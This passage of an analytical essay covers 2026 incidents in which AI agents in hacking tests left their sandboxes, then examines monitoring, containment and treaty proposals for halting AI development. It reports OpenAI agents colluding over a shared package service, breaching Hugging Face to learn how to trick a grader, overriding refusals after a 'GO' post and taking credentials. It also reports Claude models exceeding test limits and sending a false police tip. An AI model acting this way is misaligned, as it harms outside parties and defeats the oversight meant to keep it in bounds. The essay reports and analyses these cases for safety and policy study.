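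OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research prototype. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

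Some of OpenAI's usual safeguards were running during the July tests, and others were not.

| Safeguard | State during the tests |
|---|---|
| Sandbox without direct internet access | On, but agents got out |
| Security alerts for unusual network activity | On |
| Filters that block dangerous hacking requests | Off on purpose |
| A released product's instructions to stay within bounds | Absent |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Absent |
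| Monitors that read the agents' reasoning | Not running on these tests |

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters, which would have flagged the agents' work on the test itself as dangerous. That reason doesn't apply to the monitors, because a monitor can watch an agent without stopping its work. OpenAI already used monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents.

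### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. On May 12, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking any other agent with the file to upload it. The note was in an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they all shared this service, and others soon found the note and left their own. By May 26, some agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

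An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. This was OpenAI's first warning, but the people who led the response to later alerts never understood its significance.

The second warning came on June 27, when a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed, and on July 5 staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control. They rebuilt the service, closed the route they had found and restarted the hacking tests on July 7.

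Agents got back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8 and set up a new message board that day. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there over the next five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

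Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

Meanwhile, the agents had gained full administrator access to a cluster of computers in OpenAI's own research systems. That activity set off the July 19 alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Some of the agents involved that day ran on another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, and used access that earlier agents had left behind. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it publicly disclosed the connection the next day.

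Hugging Face had stopped the attack six days before the agents' developer noticed it. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people should put much of their protection outside AI systems. But the agents had already spent two days inside Hugging Face's systems, and a hospital or a power company might have suffered much more in that time.

### Agents that already had the answers

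ExploitGym contains tasks that nobody can complete as intended, because the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in. In OpenAI's tests before the incident, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

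(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a very large budget could not succeed legitimately and had no good way to give up.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers when they attacked Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents would have passed with the flags they already had.

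Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and resumed. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined the attack.

A few agents refused. One called the activity "clearly unethical", and some tried to stop others from moving private data. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would manipulate a person outside the test. Kraus had hoped that large numbers of AI agents would resist any one system that tried to seize power. In July, most went along with the group. However, nearly all of them were copies of one model, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a more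 varied population would act.

The agents' search for unforeseen routes fits the case for a halt, but it is weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power over people. They were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. Even so, this narrow aim led them into another company's systems, and some stopped working on their own tasks to collect credentials and gain access that might be useful to the group later.

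A weakness of the outside investigation is that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The three researchers used it because they had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that it once failed to make clear that an action was malicious. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule that out. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

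### Safeguards that OpenAI had left off

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a released product. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but such a large drop suggests that these models were not determined to escape, since a model that was would largely ignore instructions to stay within bounds.

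Making each agent a hundred times less likely to attack wouldn't necessarily have reduced the danger a hundredfold, because the agents shared what they learned, and a single one that found a way out could have shown it to all the rest. If each agent had decided independently, about 7 would have attacked instead of 700, and so few might never have found each other.

The monitoring results are stronger evidence that known safeguards would have been enough. OpenAI found that the system it had in late August for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so the monitors had plenty to detect. But OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to the incident, and the system it had in July might not have done as well.

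An earlier alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". In June, OpenAI staff had an alert, knew which test had caused it and knew about the message board, but they let the test continue. They could have stopped the agents at that point without any advance in AI safety.

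### Flaws that nobody knew about

OpenAI had tested the sandbox before using it, but the agents got out by combining several zero-days. When staff closed one route in early July, the agents found another within about a day of the tests restarting. Brian, the defender in Anderson's example, had the same problem, because fixing one bug left the attacker with plenty of others.

Cotra, one of the three investigators, told Axios that concentrating on secure test environments was a "losing battle". Developers can strengthen their sandboxes, but their agents will be much more capable six months later and will still look for holes if they have the same motives. Cotra wants researchers to work on the motives instead, and wants enforceable rules for all developers.

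Although the flaws were new, the design had a weakness that had been understood for decades. Saltzer and Schroeder advised in 1975 that users of a secure system should share as few of its parts as possible. OpenAI gave large numbers of agents access to the same package service, at first with the same login. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had broken out of its sandbox, but the agent used the package service to get around them. The barrier between agents and the barrier to the internet therefore both failed through the same service. Engineers could have looked for this common-cause failure without knowing about any particular flaw.

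There is fairly good evidence that known safeguards would have worked for the models of July 2026. OpenAI could have monitored the agents' reasoning, stopped the test in June or given each agent its own supply of packages. Cotra's argument is about later models, and one incident can't show how quickly they will overcome improved defenses. But the incident does show that a company can test a sandbox carefully, see it fail, repair it and still be wrong a day later about whether it is secure.

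### What OpenAI stopped and changed

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym tests on July 19 and cut the sandboxes' outgoing network access the next day. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. Nothing suggests that the model was resisting, yet OpenAI took more than a week to find and stop every running version, and a system that tried to stay hidden would presumably take longer to shut down.

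OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", because the evidence about Astra's hacking abilities had also made them necessary.

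OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. Much of the other work on Astra-class models also had to wait until staff moved it to more secure environments, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in the move. OpenAI said the changes had come at great cost and had delayed its frontier research. Amodei cited the intrusion as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

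Staff must pause an activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, a rule that directly addresses the mistake of June 27. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, and is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

Some of OpenAI's changes target the agents' motives. The company is rewarding models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and is training them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. These are sensible responses to the July incident, but OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble it.

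### Claude on the open internet

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during three hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, so it didn't have to break out of a sandbox to reach those systems. As in OpenAI's tests, the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

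Anthropic did not find all of these cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found nothing else as serious.

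Claude's behavior was less alarming than that of OpenAI's agents in some respects. Each incident involved a single agent, which kept to its assigned exercise and never tried to conceal its actions. In some cases the model tried to stop. Claude's instructions also said that nothing it attacked was real. Anthropic tested whether this explained the attacks by altering one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked after acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

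In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into and deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organizations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the failures to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company has since built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a stronger design than an alert that gives staff half an hour to decide, provided that the classifier detects the attempt.

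Anthropic also reviewed recent tests of unreleased models in its own sandboxes. It found that models had exploited configuration mistakes, but found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach an outside system. That supports the view that existing containment can work when people set it up properly, at least for models that are not working together in large numbers.

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider set of cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about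 unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Anthropic rated these actions as much less severe than the earlier incidents and said they had minimal real-world effects. They are still useful evidence because they didn't all come from hacking tests. In September, Anthropic had suggested that the misbehavior in its first four incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything. The October cases show the same tendency to get around a restriction to finish a task.

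### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

The most encouraging figures since the summer come from Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November. Pachocki likewise describes Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers have evidently learned to reduce this kind of behavior even as their models became better at hacking.

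A rate of 3.1% is still high for systems that companies run in large numbers. OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and 3.1% of just 10,000 agents would be 310. However, most real sandboxes are stronger than the one in Anthropic's tests and would give agents fewer chances.

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in the real world harder to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that a model suspects a test in nine scenarios out of ten and always behaves well in those, but breaks out in 31% of the others. Its overall rate would be

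0.1 × 31% = 3.1%

Such a model would look more than 12 times better than Mythos 5 in tests but be only slightly better when it thought nobody was testing it. There is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way. Mythos 5 attacked even when it had more reason to think its targets were real, so believing it was in a test doesn't explain much about its attacks. But the fall from 39% to 3.1% alone doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

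Written reasoning could help to settle this, but Pachocki warns that developers are becoming less able to rely on it.

In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. In METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

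Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR also agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was low for the July models, this time after seeing much more of Anthropic's private data. Supporters of guardrails can fairly cite both reviews as evidence that no emergency existed in July. But if limited capability was the main protection against misaligned models, developers are deliberately removing it, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in the autumn as before.

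## Could a halt be enforced?

METR thought the main protection against a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was that they were not very capable. A halt would preserve that protection by keeping capabilities where they are. But a halt would also need safeguards, which some companies and governments would have strong reasons to evade.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), MIRI's technical governance team sets out a detailed plan for a treaty that would stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using today's models. The halt might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and broadly agreed on methods that would work for a superintelligence.

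### MIRI's draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Most frontier development happens in these two countries, and neither is likely to stop without the other. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only these two countries stopped, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in nearly every other country, offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, if necessary, imposing sanctions on those that refused.

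The agreement would set two limits on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low enough to ban repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

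Inspectors can look for chips, though they can't count calculations from outside a building. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a few suppliers. Intelligence and police agencies would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new chips as manufacturers produced them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

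A rough calculation shows what that rule achieves. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If it runs at half speed in practice, 16 of them manage

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that rate, a small hidden cluster could pass the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP without approval in about two weeks, but it would need about four years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Inside monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones. They would have continuous physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could do some of the checking, but these aren't ready yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, judged that countries could verify rules for AI data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require new verification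 hardware in data centers, plus a data center, checked by both sides, that could analyze sensitive information without revealing it. In July 2026, MIRI was still studying whether limits on the connections between chips could show that the chips weren't training a model.

The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms can make models more capable without extra chips. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on forbidden projects. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research. Work on specialized systems, such as self-driving cars, could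 continue.

If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If other methods failed, states could carry out narrowly targeted cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement.

Scher and colleagues thought this plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025. They warned that technical progress could weaken it, that it was hard to predict how well enforcement would work, and that governments didn't yet have the political will. They therefore also described a staged version that starts with transparency and measures to build trust.

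Technical progress since the draft agreement was written has made a halt harder to enforce. The agreement was meant to stop development before AI could substantially automate AI research. Once a model can do that, limits on training aren't enough, because people could use the model to find better algorithms. Governments would also have to control how people run it, which would be more invasive. By November 2026, AI was already greatly speeding up Anthropic's research, so a halt adopted now would probably need controls on the use of the strongest existing models, which the draft agreement doesn't provide.

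### How a fixed limit erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Suppose these gains multiply what a given amount of computing power can achieve by g each year. After t years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows a model that would have needed

10^24 × g^t

at the start. If g = 3, the limit buys 3^3 = 27 times as much after three years. To keep the permitted models no more capable than before, the coalition would have to lower the limit to 10^24 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

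The allowance of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall by the same factor, to less than one chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The results in the table depend heavily on g. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take to train a model equivalent to one that takes 10^24 FLOP today.

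| Yearly gain, g | What the limit buys after 3 years | Limit needed to offset the gain | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times as much | 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 months |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |
| 20 | 8,000 times | 1.25 × 10^20 | 4 hours |
| 60 | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10^18 | 10 minutes |

The usual estimate that g is 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects similar figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Amodei guessed in 2025 that g was about 4.

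MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates. Catch-up progress is how quickly the training compute needed to reach a capability level falls after some model has reached it. For each level, the analysis fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for the least training compute. The median result was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The post forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold.

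The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The MIRI analysis also includes later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which have become much more important. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed in the discussion of the post that 3 is too low for catch-up progress. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* considered yearly gains of 16 to 26 reasonable, or slightly high, as a measure of the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but thought they overstated catch-up progress itself. A developer can train a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at everything else.

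Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the yearly gain is severalfold, possibly tenfold or more, but calls existing estimates incredibly uncertain. It also says that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, much of the gain would continue despite a ban on algorithms research, and the coalition would have to restrict work on data too.

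The last two rows of the table are not forecasts. Developers often use a strong model's output to train a cheaper one, so catch-up progress may slow if nobody is building stronger models. A ban on research should slow it too. But progress can also be sudden. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

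A treaty with a fixed limit will therefore eventually stop working, and nobody can calculate in advance when. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition change the limits, but it would need reliable estimates of g to know how far to lower them. The research ban is meant to keep g small, but Carlsmith points out that governments would find research much harder to monitor than chips. As algorithms improve, any chips outside the controls become more dangerous, which could limit how long a halt lasts.

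A limit on training also doesn't cover improvements from letting a finished model work longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues worry that such methods could make progress depend less on large training runs, which are the easiest part of AI development to detect.

### Secret projects and countries that refuse

A cheat could divide a large training run among many small sites, each with 16 chips or fewer. If spreading out the work didn't slow it down, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only four sites to finish in a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 4,000 sites and 63,000 chips, costing roughly $2 billion. Four sites might not be very hard to hide, but at first they could produce only a model weaker than DeepSeek-R1. The larger project would be very hard to hide at first, but with g = 3 it would need about 150 sites after three years.

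MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a network of sites illicitly training AI together would be highly unlikely to stay secret. The sites would have to exchange data. Their operators could disguise the traffic, but an inspector who found one site might be able to trace the others. This is good reason to expect a coalition to catch a very large network, but weaker reason to expect it to catch a small one, and small networks become more useful as algorithms improve.

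A government could instead hide a whole data center. Scher and colleagues think that large secret facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they come to see superintelligence as strategically valuable. This is one reason the group wants to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Finding existing chips would matter even if, as critics predict, new ones soon greatly outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. Asking countries to declare their chips voluntarily wouldn't be enough, since the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some.

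The proposed coalition would block exports of chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement, then use sanctions and possibly force. Those countries would find it hard to build a frontier model without chips from the coalition's suppliers. These measures might work against a small country with few chips, but using them against a nuclear power could start a war, so the threat would be much less credible. The United States and China are both nuclear powers, and the coalition needs both of them. If either decided to leave, the halt would probably end.

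A paper described in a LessWrong post by eva b recommends that middle powers form their own binding agreement to prevent superintelligence, without the superpowers. The alternative, which the post calls a "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with a superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after it wins the race. An agreement among middle powers might create pressure for a wider one, but by itself it wouldn't stop the leading developers.

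### Stockpiled chips

Scher and colleagues would let existing data centers keep running so that people could keep using today's models. This makes it easier for a country to break out of the agreement. A country that had a million H100s and expelled the inspectors could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 23 days. The other countries would know at once, but they would have only weeks to respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the coalition instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the less drastic course because it is politically easier and preserves the benefits of existing AI, but they acknowledge that they may not have struck the best balance.

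Chips made during a halt could also make its end dangerous. Suppose the world's stock of chips doubled each year during a three-year halt while algorithms improved threefold each year (g = 3). When the halt ended, developers would have 2^3 × 3^3 = 216 times as much effective computing power as when it began. They might use it all at once and skip the intermediate models in which they would have noticed problems. The coalition could reduce this risk by limiting chip production or raising the training limit gradually. Scher and colleagues suggest that a cautious, globally monitored project might be a condition for lifting the restrictions. None of these remedies would help if the halt collapsed suddenly.

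### Defense and concentrated power

Pachocki's argument that defenders need better AI is much weaker if everyone obeys a halt. Scher and colleagues add that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favor attackers so strongly that better defenses may not be enough. But if somebody cheats, they could have a stronger model than any defender, so defense as well as compliance depends on good verification.

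Enforcement would give a few officials great power over computing and research. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this power, but think the alternative is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. They add that governments already monitor communications, inspect nuclear facilities and restrict publication of some nuclear research. They propose limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

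This answer is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Everyone else is choosing between new surveillance powers and roughly the world as it is. The draft also puts only two governments on the council at first, one of them authoritarian. Each could check the other, but if they agreed on something harmful, researchers in either country and people everywhere else would have little protection.

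### Four possible responses to advanced AI

In the *Summary* of its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI compares a halt with three alternatives. It considers how well each would prevent loss of control, misuse, war, and permanent rule by an authoritarian power.

| Response | What governments would do | Main dangers, according to MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Build the ability to stop AI development, then probably use it | Some risk of centralized power |
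| US national project | Race to superintelligence, keep it secret and control AI worldwide | Loss of control, war, authoritarian rule |
| Light touch | Leave most decisions to companies | Loss of control, misuse |
| Threat of sabotage | Deter dangerous projects by threatening to attack them | War, and failure to find projects in time |

MIRI concludes that only the off switch and halt keeps the danger acceptably low. That ranking depends heavily on its belief that building superintelligence with current methods would probably lead to loss of control. Someone who thought this unlikely could reasonably worry more about war or concentrated power, and might prefer light regulation. The options also overlap more than the table suggests, because MIRI's agreement relies on the threat of sabotage as a last resort, which carries some of the same risk of war.

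MIRI's off switch, which resembles what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", would consist of the laws, inspectors and technology for stopping dangerous AI projects. MIRI thinks these could take years to create. Creating them is also risky, because governments could misuse a system for tracking chips and researchers even if they never ordered a halt.

### What governments have proposed

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt frontier development, but only in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office presents this as holding companies to their own promises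 to stop if their safeguards proved inadequate.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw existing frontier models, since the sponsors themselves say that today's models can automate research. Because the bill forbids even possessing such a system, on this reading it would go further than MIRI's agreement, which lets people keep using today's models. Banning traits avoids the problem of a FLOP limit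 becoming less effective over time. But developers can check a planned training run against a FLOP limit in advance, while they may not learn that a model has a banned trait until after training it.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he hopes some Republicans would support. Such a bill would stop the most worrying kind of research but could leave other frontier training legal.

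A US law can't bind developers in other countries. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that some people in the technology industry oppose a domestic pause without an international agreement. The Casar-Sanders bill would direct the US government to seek one.

Talks between the United States and China have not produced anything close to a halt. At a September summit in Washington, the two governments created a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed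 that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how this would work, Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

These steps could be useful, because MIRI's staged plan also begins with building trust. A channel for reporting incidents might later carry warnings about suspected violations. But the two governments have announced neither limits on training nor inspections of each other's data centers. Their leaders also seem to disagree. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. That week, Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins".

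Britain's proposed Manchester Compact wouldn't halt frontier development either. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree on it when Britain holds the presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None limits how capable a model may become. However, a strict reading of the requirement that people can step in might rule out a system nobody could control, and independent checks could give governments some of the information they would need for a halt.

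Britain will seek this international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can use its presidency to lead, but needs the support of the United States and China.

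## Comparing the risks of the options over time

A risk that looks small in one year can become large over decades, whether people continue development, pace it or halt it. If an irreversible failure has the same chance p every year, the chance that it happens within n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A constant yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 26% over 30 years, and one of 0.1% to about 3%. But the yearly risk will probably change as capabilities and safeguards do. If it starts at 1% and halves each year, the total never exceeds about 2%, however long development continues.

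| Yearly chance, starting at 1% | Total over 10 years | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by a tenth each year | 15% | 82% |
| Stays the same | 10% | 26% |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 6% | 9% |
| Halves each year | 2% | 2% |

All four cases start with the same risk, so nobody could tell from a safe first year or two which case applies. The dispute is therefore partly about whether safeguards will improve faster than capabilities add danger. Escape rates fell in Anthropic's autumn tests, but capabilities were also growing quickly.

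Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) argue in the magazine Nautilus that keeping AI safe for a decade or two isn't enough, because humanity could last for billions of years. Over that time, any constant yearly chance of failure makes eventual failure almost certain. But the same reasoning applies to a halt. If a halt has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasts 30 years is 0.95^30, or about 21%. A halt is therefore more promising as a way to gain time for a solution than as a permanent substitute for one. This is a problem for Hunt and Yampolskiy's position, because they think no solution exists.

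### When delay lowers the risk

Delay gives researchers time to improve safeguards, but it also gives existing AI systems more time to do harm. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) weighs these effects using a model of AI development. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

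Keeping a model in use adds some danger every month. Training a stronger one adds danger that depends on the size of the advance, not on how long it takes. If H is the sum of all this danger over time, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is the continuous version of the yearly formula. A short pause lowers H if

m × A > w

Here m is the rate at which safety research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger from the current model.

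In Gan's example, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. At the start, m × A is about 0.12 and w is about 0.002, so a pause removes roughly 50 times as much danger as it adds. By month 16, a pause adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is itself dangerous and little later danger is left for research to reduce.

The 75% comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which uses it only as an example. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give medians of 5 to 10%.

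The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when smarter models can help with safety research. Gan finds that slowing down late can be right if research becomes more productive as models improve and earlier lessons lose much of their value. In one such case, a year-long pause works best if it starts in month 9, when it leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe. Starting immediately leaves a 30% chance, so a pause that comes too early may still achieve most of the benefit.

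The results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan describes a policy that spends a year entirely on safety research, then resumes development while putting most computing power into safety. The policy leaves an 8% risk even if research is about 30% less productive than the example assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. But if safety research achieves nothing, stretching development from 18 months to 30 by limiting research raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because dangerous models stay in use for longer.

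A limit on monthly risk can also allow a large total. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing each company about a 1% existential risk per month. If three companies each used their full allowance, and their risks were independent, the total over 18 months would be
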